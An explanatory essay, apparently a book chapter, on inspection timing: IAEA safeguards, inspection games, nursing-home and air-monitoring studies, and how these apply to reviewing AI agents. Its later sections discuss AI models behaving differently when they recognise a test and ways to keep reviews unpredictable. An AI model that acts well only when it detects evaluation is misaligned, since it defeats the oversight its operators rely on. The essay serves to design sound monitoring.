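The formulas for the best review interval need an estimate of how often faults start or how fast an agent drifts. Nuclear inspectors have no good estimate of how often a government will secretly take material for a bomb, the event that worries them most, because it is so rare. Instead, they work out how long the government would need to make the material into weapon parts, and try to inspect often enough to discover the diversion before then.

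The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, runs these inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept them. Inspectors compare a facility's records with the material actually there to check whether any has been removed without being declared, which is called diversion.

### From conversion time to inspection interval

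The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction.

Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium metal needs little further work, but plutonium in used reactor fuel is mixed with highly radioactive waste and takes months to extract. The IAEA stated in the 2001 edition of the glossary that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and it set three "timeliness goals" on that basis.

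| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other unused compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

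The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumption that the government has already built and tested everything it needs to process the material and has finished the weapon's other components. They exclude only the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

Even so, the goals are looser than the principle behind them, because each is at or beyond the slow end of the range of conversion times. If a government took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish making the weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. The goals are probably a compromise between how often the conversion times require inspections and how many the agency can make.

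The cost formulas minimise average cost, so they give very long intervals for very rare faults. The IAEA instead limits the longest time a diversion could go unnoticed, however unlikely the diversion is. When its analysts map the routes by which a country could obtain weapon material, they consider what is technically possible and don't judge whether the government wants a bomb.

Frequent inspections are mainly meant to detect abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once. A government could also take a little at a time. To detect that, inspectors check a material balance, usually once a year. They add what came in to the starting stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. Measurement errors limit what this can reveal. For a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1%. If the plant handles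 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

### Current practice

The IAEA no longer applies one inspection timetable everywhere. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe a shift from planning inspections facility by facility, through a combined approach developed around 2000, to planning for a country as a whole, which began in 2004. One reason for the shift was the discovery in the 1990s that some countries had nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Rules for individual facilities can also miss what a country could do by combining material from several sites. A site that holds and handles no more than 5 kg of plutonium, less than a significant quantity, may receive at most one routine inspection a year, but two such sites together could supply enough for a bomb.

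The 2022 glossary still ties the frequency of routine inspections at larger facilities to the timeliness goals, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three values. Instead, the agency sets targets for each country, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. To meet them, it chooses how often and how thoroughly to inspect. The plan depends partly on the country's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation.

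Some countries qualify for lighter inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries with full safeguards agreements also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A run of clean inspections at declared sites isn't enough for this conclusion, because the agency also has to look for signs of undeclared activity anywhere in the country.

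In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 sites, an average of two or three per site.

Inspections in Iran show how the timetable works and where it falls short. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes inspections at the Bushehr power plant as a regular quarterly activity, which matches the three-month goal for used fuel. Inspectors went there on 1–3 June. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, by the journalist Liechtenstein (2026), reports that they went again on 12–15 September.

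But the agency has been unable to verify Iran's most sensitive uranium since June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked several nuclear sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or about ten significant quantities. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors should check such material every month. By mid-November 2026, they had been unable to do so for seventeen months, and Liechtenstein reports that Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while under threat of further attack. A review schedule offers no protection if the reviewed party, or a war, can keep the reviewer out. The 2001 glossary lists denial of access as an anomaly, alongside broken seals and missing material.

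### Inspections without warning

If a government knows when inspectors are coming, it can prepare. The IAEA lists several ways to hide a diversion of nuclear material, including falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another site until the inspectors have left.

For routine inspections, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. But the standard safeguards agreement lets it make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. At enrichment plants, for example, inspectors can ask at short notice to see the centrifuge halls, in case the operator is enriching uranium beyond the level it has declared.

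At plants that make reactor fuel, the agency uses short-notice random inspections. The operator continually files data about its operations in an electronic "mailbox". When inspectors arrive on a randomly chosen date, they compare the plant with the data already filed. Since the operator files each declaration without knowing whether an inspection will follow, it can't adjust the figures to suit the visit. Inspectors could therefore check any transfer of material, although they are present for only some transfers.

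Random visits alone can't guarantee a maximum interval between inspections. If inspectors had a one-in-thirty chance of coming each day, they would visit once a month on average, but 36% of the gaps between visits would be longer than 30 days. Later models of inspection timing examine this conflict between unpredictability and a guaranteed maximum interval. The safeguards agreement avoids it by using unannounced visits to supplement the routine schedule.

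### The inspection game

The mathematics of how often an inspector must visit to deter cheating goes back to studies of arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

In the simplest version, there is one period. A party gains g if it breaks the rules and gets away with it, loses b if an inspector catches it, and gets nothing if it complies. If the inspector comes with probability p and never misses a violation, breaking the rules is worth on average

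(1 − p) × g − p × b.

This is zero when p = g/(g + b). Any higher probability makes compliance the better choice.

If g is 1 and b is 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 8%, the party would still gain 0.20 on average from a violation, while at 12% it would lose 0.20. A large penalty can therefore replace many inspections, if the inspector can impose it.

Inspectors who miss violations have to come more often. If they catch a fraction c of violations, the chance of getting caught is p × c, so the threshold becomes g/(c × (g + b)). An inspector who catches half of violations must come 20% of the time. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment caught 13.6%, and an inspector with that catch rate would have to come 74% of the time. Below a catch rate of 10%, even constant inspection would not deter the party.

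### Why both sides randomise, and what a promise changes

The threshold deters a party only if the party believes the inspector will keep inspecting. Suppose the inspector loses 1 unit for each inspection and 25 for each violation that goes unnoticed. It loses 5 for a violation it catches, on top of the 1 for the inspection, because the rules still failed to prevent the violation.

| | Party complies | Party violates |
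|---|---|---|
| Inspector comes | Inspector −1, party 0 | Inspector −6, party −9 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, party 0 | Inspector −25, party +1 |

If the party is sure to comply, the inspector would rather stay away and save the cost. But if the inspector is sure to stay away, the party would rather violate. The inspector would then want to come, and the party would want to comply again. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

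The inspector therefore comes 10% of the time, which makes violating and complying equally attractive to the party. The party violates with a probability q that makes the inspector's average loss the same whether the inspector comes or stays away. The inspector loses 1 + 5q on average by coming and 25q by staying away, so q is 5% and the average loss is 1.25 per period.

If the inspector can announce an inspection probability slightly above 10% and be trusted to keep to it, perhaps by drawing lots in public, the party does better by complying. There are then no violations, and the inspector loses only about 0.10 per period, the average cost of inspecting. Inspections are almost exactly as frequent as before, so the reduction of more than 90% in the inspector's loss comes entirely from the promise.

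Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced it to inspection games in 1966, and it fits nuclear safeguards quite well. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector tells the inspected party the procedures in advance, and concludes that under reasonable assumptions the party will then comply.

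The promise also changes the effect of a higher penalty. If b rises from 9 to 19 and the inspector can't commit, inspections fall to 5%, but the party still violates 5% of the time, because q depends only on the inspector's costs. If the inspector can commit, the party keeps complying with half as many inspections.

The promise is hard to keep because, once everyone complies, each inspection finds nothing and looks like a waste of money. If the inspector starts skipping inspections and the other side notices, they are both back in the game without commitment.

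### When the inspections can run out

Real inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer time. In a 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Melvin Dresher studied the case where the inspected party can count the visits and plans at most one violation. In the game as *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) presents it, the inspector must decide in each period whether to use a visit or save it.

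In an example with two periods and one inspection, the inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The inspected party scores the opposite. The first period can go four ways.

- If the inspector comes and the party violates, the inspector scores +1.
- If the inspector comes and the party waits, no inspection is left, so the party violates safely in the second period and the inspector scores −1.
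- If the inspector stays away and the party violates, the inspector scores −1.
- If the inspector stays away and the party waits, the inspector is certain to come in the second period. The party complies, and the score is 0.

Let p be the chance that the inspector comes in the first period. If the party violates immediately, the inspector's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the party waits, the average score is −p. The party will choose the option that is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. That gives 2p − 1 = −p, so p is one third and the average score is −1/3.

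The inspector thus saves the visit for the second period two-thirds of the time. An even split would be worse, because the party could wait until the second period and get away with a violation half the time. Saving the visit helps because the threat of inspection deters the party until the visit is used.

Von Stengel's general solution for one visit over n periods, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of b, gives the party an expected gain of (n − 1)/(n + b). Over ten weeks with a penalty of 9, that is 9/19, or about 0.47. The inspector should visit in each of the first nine weeks with a probability of 1/19, and in the last week with a probability of 10/19.

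A weekly lottery does much better with the same average number of visits. If the inspector has a 10% chance of coming each week, there is still one visit every ten weeks on average, but the party can expect to gain nothing from a violation in any week. Waiting doesn't help the party either, because a visit this week doesn't make one next week less likely. In the terms used earlier, the inspection hazard stays constant. The drawback is an uneven workload, with no visit in about 35% of ten-week periods and two or more in 26%. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency and a public random draw instead of a fixed number of visits.

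Maschler showed that in Dresher's game, an inspector who can commit to the probabilities of inspecting faces no violations as long as visits remain. After the last visit, the party knows it won't be inspected again, so it violates. Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector loses 0.5 from a caught violation and still loses 1 from a missed one. Commitment then cuts the inspector's average loss from 2/3 to 1/3. The remaining loss comes from the one time in three when the inspector uses the only visit in the first period.

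### What carries over to AI agents

The IAEA's way of setting intervals applies to an AI agent with little change. Its operator decides what loss would be serious, works out how quickly the agent could cause it, and makes sure that

time between reviews + time to finish a review and act on it < time to serious harm.

Suppose the online shop considers a loss of $50,000 serious. Its refund agent could wrongly pay out up to $100,000 a week, reaching that threshold in three and a half days, so a weekly review is too slow. If the shop limits total refunds to $6,000 a day, reaching $50,000 takes more than eight days, and a weekly review leaves just over a day to act. Like leaving plutonium in used fuel, the limit gives reviewers more time.

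Like the agency's estimates, this calculation assumes the worst case, in which a fault starts just after a review and does damage as fast as the agent's permissions allow. The result is the same whether the cause is a careless edit, a vendor's update or a deliberate attack, so an operator can apply the rule without assuming anything about motives. The operator can also calculate the interval that minimises average cost and use the shorter of the two.

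A reviewer who sometimes misses faults needs several chances to catch them before the harm becomes serious. If each review independently catches half of the faults present, three reviews in that time catch 88% of them and four catch 94%. When an action does all its harm at once, no interval is short enough, so the check has to come before the action.

The IAEA's conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001, because they depend on chemistry and engineering, but an agent's time to harm can change in a minute. If someone raises a refund agent's payment limit from $50 to $500, its time to serious harm falls by 90%, assuming there is no limit on the daily total. Operators should therefore recalculate the interval whenever an agent's permissions change. Operators should also count agents together, as the IAEA now does with a country's facilities, because ten copies of an agent with the same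 fault would reach the threshold in a tenth of the time.

Slow losses call for something like a material balance. A few dozen small wrong refunds a week might not stand out in a sample of forty cases, but the shop could add up a quarter's refunds for returned goods and compare them with the goods that came back.

The inspection game is harder to apply to AI agents because it assumes a party that weighs gains against penalties. An agent's vendor may be such a party. Suppose a vendor could save $10,000 a month by secretly substituting a cheaper model, but would lose $190,000 in business if the customer proved it. A 5% chance of detection each month would remove the incentive, so a customer whose test detects half of such substitutions would need to run it in at least 10% of months, chosen at random. The company that operates an agent may face a similar choice if a regulator or client inspects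 it.

By the same formula, if a customer gains a $40 refund from a fake photograph and loses only a $2 account when caught, the shop would have to detect 95% of such claims to deter them. It would do better to make accounts harder to replace or to delay payment.

The agent itself probably fits the game worst. A refund agent that skips eligibility checks because a colleague shortened its instructions isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a higher chance of review won't make it follow the procedure. Reviews help in that case only by finding the fault so that someone can fix it, and g/(g + b) can't be used to work out how often to hold them. Random timing could still be useful, whether or not the agent cares about penalties. If an agent behaved differently when it could tell that a review was coming, random timing would let the reviewer see its ordinary work.

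Agent reviews should also have a version of the mailbox, a log that neither the agent nor its vendor can edit. The agent's actions should go into this log before anyone selects cases for review. If a vendor refuses access to these records, the customer should treat the refusal as a warning sign and review the whole configuration.

Operators, like inspectors, may be tempted to stop checking. After six months of clean reviews, checking forty cases a week will look like wasted effort to a manager. If the shop writes the sampling rate into its contract with the vendor and has a program select the cases, the manager can cut the reviews only by openly deciding to. Otherwise, staff can skip reviews in busy weeks until they no longer do them at all.

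## Predictable or surprise inspections: nursing homes in the United States

American rules require nursing home inspections to be unannounced and no more than 15 months apart. The time limit lets homes predict roughly when inspectors will come, and Gandhi and colleagues have measured how homes respond.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of nursing home care, sets the rules, and state agencies inspect the homes. A team of up to five people spends about five days in the home, interviewing residents and staff and checking for more than 200 kinds of violation. CMS publishes the findings, which carry the most weight in a home's star rating. A home that fails to correct violations within six months risks losing its public funding.

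The average gap between nursing home inspections is about a year, and 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For about 35 weeks after an inspection, the chance of another in any given week is close to zero. If none has happened by then, the weekly chance climbs steeply. Gandhi and colleagues also plotted this chance for mines, public housing, drug factories and New York restaurants, and the time since the last visit helps predict the next one in those settings too.

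### What homes do between inspections

Researchers can usually observe compliance only on the day of an inspection. Nursing homes are an exception, because they have to file payroll records of every care worker's daily hours. Gandhi and colleagues combined these records for 2017–2019 with patient assessments and death records for 2013–2019.

A single index built from nine measures summarises each home's effort. Seven describe staffing, such as nurses' hours and weekend hours per resident. The other two are the share of patients not physically restrained and the share not given antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to keep patients quiet. The index comes from factor analysis, which assumes that one hidden quantity influences all nine measures and uses their correlations to estimate how closely each one follows it. Total care hours follow it almost perfectly, while physical restraint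 is nearly unrelated, so the index mainly measures staffing. Its unit is the standard deviation of a home's own weekly effort midway through the inspection cycle, when an inspection is unlikely.

A nursing home's effort jumps while the inspectors are in the building. It stays above normal for about 20 weeks, during which inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its violations. Effort is then low and flat until the chance of another inspection starts to climb, and then it rises again. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same pattern. Over the cycle, an increase of one standard deviation in effort is associated with 5.4% fewer deaths.

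Tip-offs about the date don't seem to explain why homes behave this way. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the inspections' starting dates through a freedom-of-information request and found that staffing rose only once the inspectors had arrived. Public records show staffing rising in the days before the recorded inspection date because that date is the last day of the inspection. Homes inspected sooner than usual also received slightly more citations, which would be odd if they had known the inspection was coming.

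The change in deaths does not seem to come from homes admitting healthier patients as an inspection approached. The researchers predicted each patient's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts that predate the stay, and these predictions hardly changed over the inspection cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles also increased their effort sooner, as expected if they were responding to the risk of a visit.

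The 5.4% figure is a less certain measure of the effect of extra staff, because managers may also supervise more closely when an inspection is near. Any benefit from that supervision is included in the estimated effect of the index.

### Simulating other timetables

These homes have never faced fully random inspections, so Gandhi and colleagues used a model to estimate how they would respond. Each week, a simulated home chooses how much effort to make. Extra effort costs more when effort is already high, and sudden changes add further cost. If inspectors come, the expected number of violations depends 75% on effort in the latest week and 25% on effort in all earlier weeks combined. Effort in a month without an inspection therefore does little for the home's rating. The researchers chose the costs that best reproduced the observed rise in effort, then changed the inspection hazard.

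| Timetable, with one inspection about every 53 weeks | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information in an average week |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date that homes know | 771 | 56.3% |

Making inspection dates unpredictable would save 10% more lives than the current timetable, about the same gain as doing 10% more inspections. Perfectly regular dates would save 12.9% fewer.

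Random timing raises average effort because each increase in the chance of inspection adds less effort than the last. Suppose a home's effort equals the square root of its weekly chance of inspection, in percent. If that chance is zero in half of all weeks and 4% in the other half, average effort is (0 + 2)/2, or 1. If it is 2% every week, the number of inspections is the same, but average effort is √2, or about 1.41.

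Extra inspections would also save somewhat more lives if inspection dates were random. Adding 25% more would save another 226 lives a year under the current timetable and another 247 with random dates. The paper's introduction says that extra inspections are 50% more effective when they are unpredictable, but these totals imply about 9%.

With random inspection dates, the regulator can account for 1.5 percentage points less of the variation in quality, a reduction of 2.7%. That percentage understates the loss in what inspections contribute, because 46.7 points of the total come from lasting differences between homes, which the model assumes the regulator already knows. Inspections add only 9.6 points, and random timing reduces this to 8.1, a loss of about 16%.

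The loss from randomising would also be larger if inspections were more frequent. According to the estimates, the temporary part of a home's quality fades by half in about 13 weeks, so the regulator knows little about it for most of the year under any timetable. A rough calculation with the same estimates suggests that if inspections came every nine weeks, the loss from randomising them would be about six points instead of 1.5. An operator who reviews an AI agent often relative to how fast it drifts could therefore lose more from random dates than the nursing-home regulator would.

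The model's prediction for random timing doesn't go far beyond the data. Homes would face a constant chance of inspection of about 1.9% a week, which they already face for a short time in every cycle. The prediction for fixed dates goes further beyond the data, because no home knew its inspection date. The law is a larger obstacle to random inspections, because if they came at a constant rate averaging one every 53 weeks, about 29% of the gaps between them would exceed the 15-month limit.

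The regulator, CMS (2026), announced in July that about 12% of homes, those with top ratings and clean recent records, would qualify for a less thorough inspection. PALTmed (2026), an organisation for medical professionals in long-term care, reports that this inspection takes roughly half as long as a standard one and that the 15-month limit between inspections still applies to all homes. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), which campaigns for residents, objects that conditions can change quickly when staff or managers leave. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that just under half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which a good record can reveal. The rest can change well before the next inspection, which gives the objection some support.

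### Cleaner air on the monitored day

Inspections on fixed dates show what happens on other days only if the inspected days resemble them. Air pollution monitoring in the United States offers a way to test this, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a calendar that schedules many monitors to measure one day in every six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that using this schedule instead of measuring every day reduced a site's annual cost from about $41,000 to about $21,000.

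Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to track particle pollution on the five days out of six when some monitoring sites took no measurements. From 2001 to 2013, pollution near 1,193 sites was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. There was no such gap near sites that measured daily. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap there disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days without making up for it on the others.

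A gap of 1.6% is small, but it was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. A regulator who relied on the monitored days would then have underestimated average pollution by more than 5% in counties at risk of breaking the rules.

Local governments probably helped create the gap. Counties that exceed the limits face penalties, and cities were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. Individual factories would have found it harder to coordinate a cutback across a whole area.

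Measuring every third day seems to have removed most of the problem. The gap around sites on that schedule was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou found some signs of gaming at sites far from any daily monitor. More frequent measurement doesn't help if the monitored party can switch off the instrument. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas.

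### Why the best timing depends on the purpose

Nursing-home inspections give the public information about quality and give homes a reason to improve it. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) show mathematically in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that these two purposes are best served by different inspection schedules. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes from time to time, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when customers believe its quality is high. Each inspection costs money and makes the true quality public.

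If the regulator wants only information, fixed dates are best. A second inspection straight after the first would reveal almost nothing, because everybody has just learned the firm's quality. The regulator becomes less sure of that quality over time, until another inspection is worth its cost. Random inspections would sometimes come too early, when there is little to learn, and sometimes too late.

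If the regulator wants only to keep the firm working, the inspection hazard should be constant. Effort today pays off at the next inspection, but the payoff shrinks with the wait, both because the firm cares less about the distant future and because its quality may change in the meantime. Let a be the rate at which the payoff shrinks and T the time until the next inspection. The firm keeps working if

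average of e^(−aT) ≥ q,

where the threshold q is higher when effort is more expensive.

Under a fixed timetable, this condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is a full interval away. The longest interval that keeps the firm working is therefore ln(1/q)/a. Under a constant hazard m, the average is m/(a + m) however long ago the last inspection was, so the lowest hazard that keeps the firm working is a × q/(1 − q).

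Suppose a is 1 per year and q is 0.5. Fixed inspections must then come every 0.69 years (about 8.3 months), while random ones need to come only once a year on average. The fixed schedule requires 44% more inspections because it gives the firm far more reason to work than necessary in the last weeks before each date, whereas random inspections with a constant hazard give it just enough reason at every moment.

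When both purposes matter, the best timetable may combine predictable and random inspections. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a set period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. In the example, with a three-month period, the regulator would inspect 28% of firms as soon as it ended and the others at random, at a rate of once a year. This requires only about 3.5% more inspections than a fully random timetable and avoids visits too soon after the last one to reveal anything.

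Fixed inspection dates can still be better than random ones when the regulator cares about incentives. If inspections are cheap, a regulator who values information will carry out so many that the firm keeps up its effort even though it knows the dates. Random dates are better when inspections are expensive or effort costs the firm a lot.

The case for random inspections also depends on what an inspector can see. In the model of Varas and colleagues, as with air monitors, an inspection reveals only current conditions, so a firm can slack off after one visit and recover before the next. Gandhi and colleagues also cite a model in which an inspection reveals whether a worker has ever shirked, and the employer ends the project if so. Cleaning up before a visit doesn't help there, so fixed and random dates work equally well unless effort affects how long the project lasts.

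Effort shortens a project that ends with a breakthrough, such as the search for a new drug. An honest researcher may well have finished before a distant inspection date, so the employer never has to pay for the inspection, but a shirker probably won't have. Suppose the chance that the project is still running halves every 6 months for an honest researcher and every 12 months for a shirker. A fixed inspection after 12 months would catch 50% of shirkers and require inspecting 25% of honest researchers. If the employer instead flipped a coin to decide whether to inspect after 6 months or after about 21, it would still catch 50% of shirkers but would have to inspect 29% of honest researchers, so the fixed date is cheaper.

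When a job is to prevent breakdowns, such as keeping a chemical plant safe, effort makes the job last longer. A technician who neglects the plant may cause an accident and lose the job before a distant inspection takes place, so that inspection does little to deter neglect. Inspections in the near future deter it best, but constant inspection is too expensive. The employer can solve this by inspecting at random with a constant hazard, meaning that an inspection is equally likely at every moment, so there is always some chance that an inspector will come soon.

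Inspectors sometimes miss evidence of neglect, and sometimes neglect leaves none. If a technician has just passed an inspection, another one the next day will probably find nothing new, so inspections should be spaced out. When neglect makes a breakdown only a little more likely, this is enough to make fixed dates best again. When neglect makes a breakdown much more likely, the best timetable starts with a period without inspections. An inspection may take place when that period ends, and after that the chance of one stays constant from moment to moment. Varas and colleagues find the same pattern for a different reason, which is that the regulator gains little from learning what it already knows.

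### What randomness costs in detection delay

Suppose a fault starts at a random time and the next review always catches it. If reviews happen exactly every h days, the average delay before the fault is caught is h/2 days, as in the earlier cost formula.

If reviews come at a constant hazard, with an average of h days between them, the average delay is h. This may seem wrong, since the average gap is the same. But the gaps now vary in length, and a fault is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. In general,

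average delay = h/2 + (variance of the gaps)/(2h).

For a constant hazard, the variance is h², which adds another h/2.

A compromise is to divide the calendar into windows of h days and hold one review at a random time in each. Half of all faults start before their window's review. Their average delay until review is h/3, the average distance between two random points in the window. The other half start after the review. For these, the window ends an average of h/3 later, and the next window's review comes an average of h/2 after that, for a total delay of 5h/6. The average delay across all faults is (h/3 + 5h/6)/2, or 7h/12.

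| Timing of reviews | Average delay | With one review a week on average | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | h/2 | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| One random date in each window | 7h/12 | 4.1 days | 14 days |
| Quiet for h/2, then constant hazard | 5h/8 | 4.4 days | No limit |
| Constant hazard | h | 7 days | No limit |

These delays change the result of the earlier cost example, in which a review cost $200 and each fault cost $4,000 a day. With the best interval for each method, reviews and growing losses together cost $126 a day for fixed dates, $137 for one random date per window and $179 for a constant hazard. If surprise does nothing to prevent faults, it therefore adds 8% to the cost with one random date per window and 41% with a constant hazard.

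If surprise does prevent faults, it may be worthwhile. One random date per window breaks even if it reduces the number of faults by 14%, while a constant hazard has to cut them in half. Deterrence is worth more when faults do immediate damage, because reviews can reduce that damage only by preventing the faults. If each fault in the example also destroys $50,000 of data at once, random dates within windows break even at a reduction of about 2%, and a constant hazard at about 9%.

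### Whether surprise works on AI agents

Deterrence can't prevent honest errors, such as the refund agent's skipped eligibility checks, so surprise reviews only delay their detection. Random dates are also worse for measuring drift. The latest review is on average h/2 old with fixed dates and h old with random dates at a constant hazard, so in the drift model random dates double the uncertainty that builds up between reviews.

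Reviews on fixed dates can still miss unintentional errors that occur only on certain days. An employee who opens the forty most recent cases every Friday morning will never see a fault that occurs only on weekends. The EPA's six-day cycle avoids this because the monitored day moves through all seven days of the week. The shop could keep its Friday review and avoid the problem by drawing the forty cases from the whole week.

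The companies behind an agent, however, such as a vendor tempted to serve a cheaper model, have the same reason as nursing homes to take care before a known review date and relax afterwards. For-profit nursing homes varied their effort somewhat more than non-profit ones. Surprise reviews should help with such companies, but we can't infer how much from the 10% gain in lives saved, because that figure depends on the costs of staffing a nursing home.

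Software vendors can react to an inspection much faster than nursing homes can. A nursing home needs weeks to recruit staff, but a vendor could switch a customer to a better model in seconds. If the vendor recognised the auditor's account, it could make the switch once the audit had begun, even if the date was a surprise. The auditor's requests would therefore have to look like any other customer's. Keeping the timetable secret also matters. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) found in a simulation that a random audit schedule lost its advantage once the audited party knew its dates.

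AI models sometimes behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. This is a reason to make reviews a surprise, but choosing a random date is not enough. An agent that answers refund requests usually has no information about when the next review is due, but on any date it could detect a staged case from a customer named "Test User" or an order with impossible prices. Reviewers can avoid this problem by reading real cases after the agent has finished them, because the agent did the work before anyone selected it for review.

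An agent that behaves well whenever it spots a test may behave no better in ordinary work, however often people review it. Reviews would deter it only if it expected that someone might review its ordinary cases and acted to avoid the consequences. The studies of nursing homes and air pollution are weak evidence about whether reviews would deter an agent, because they involve organisations with money and reputations at stake.

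To test for deterrence, the shop could add a sentence to the agent's instructions in a random half of cases, saying that a person is likely to read the case, and count how often the agent skips the eligibility check in each half. Fewer skipped checks in the half with the added sentence would not prove deterrence, since the sentence might just prompt the agent to be careful. A third group of cases, in which the instructions ask for care but don't mention a review, would help separate the two explanations. An operator shouldn't count on deterrence when setting the review interval until such a test shows an effect for its agent.

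An operator can combine regular dates with surprise more easily than a nursing-home regulator can. Inspectors can't go back and watch how a home treated its patients in March, but a reviewer can read what an agent did in March if a log recorded it. The shop's employee can do her reviews on Fridays and draw cases at random from all those since her last review. Every case then has the same chance of selection, so misbehaving just after a review is no safer than misbehaving just before one, and the average delay until a review is still h/2. This requires a tamper-proof log that includes the model version and instructions the agent used for each case. A sample can still miss a fault that affects few cases.

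Random dates are more useful for checking the present state, such as which model the vendor is serving today. If the shop tests on one random date each month, a vendor that notices the test knows it is safe until the month ends, which on average is half the month. Nursing homes will notice inspectors who stay for five days, but the shop can send its test requests among thousands of ordinary ones and say nothing when the results are normal. A vendor that can't tell whether this month's test has happened faces the same risk every day, and the shop still never goes more than two months without a test.

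## Choosing by risk or by lot: factories in Gujarat and workplaces in the United States

Every American nursing home can expect an inspection within 15 months, but few other regulators can promise to inspect every site that often. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, note that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Someone reviewing an agent's log of thousands of actions also has to choose what to check. Both can pick the cases that look most dangerous or choose by lot.

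### Twice the inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits but too few inspectors to enforce them everywhere. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. A lottery assigned 480 of the plants to extra inspections. According to J-PAL, a research network that supported the project, each of these plants was due one inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator's staff could not choose which plants got the extra visits. They continued to choose which of the other 480 plants to inspect.

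The experiment roughly doubled the number of inspections but had little effect on pollution. In a survey at the end, 61% of pollution readings at comparison plants were within the legal limit. The share was 3.7 percentage points higher at plants with extra inspections, a difference barely distinguishable from chance, and average pollution did not detectably change. In the paper's supplement, Duflo and colleagues report that about 7% of readings at comparison plants were more than five times the limit, and that extra inspections barely reduced this share. Any improvement therefore came mostly from plants that were already close to complying.

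One reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Another is that inspections often had no consequences. Even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit, officials took no further action about 70% of the time, in some cases because the plant had installed new equipment.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. They estimate that half of the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those that look dirtiest might get ten. Inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of inspections assigned at random.

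That factor of three comes from a simulation that relies on assumptions about the regulator's goals and how plants weigh penalties against cleaning costs. The evidence that the regulator could recognise dirty plants is more direct. In the year after the survey, comparison plants with readings above five times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections than compliant ones, although the researchers had never shown the regulator those readings.

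Even so, the regulator could observe only about 2% of the variation in pollution that a plant's basic characteristics left unexplained, according to the model's estimates. Targeting can still help with such poor information because a dirty plant has more pollution to remove. Equipment that halves a plant's emissions removes six times as much pollution at a plant at six times the limit as at a plant at the limit. The dirtier plant also faces a higher expected penalty, so an inspection is more likely to make it act.

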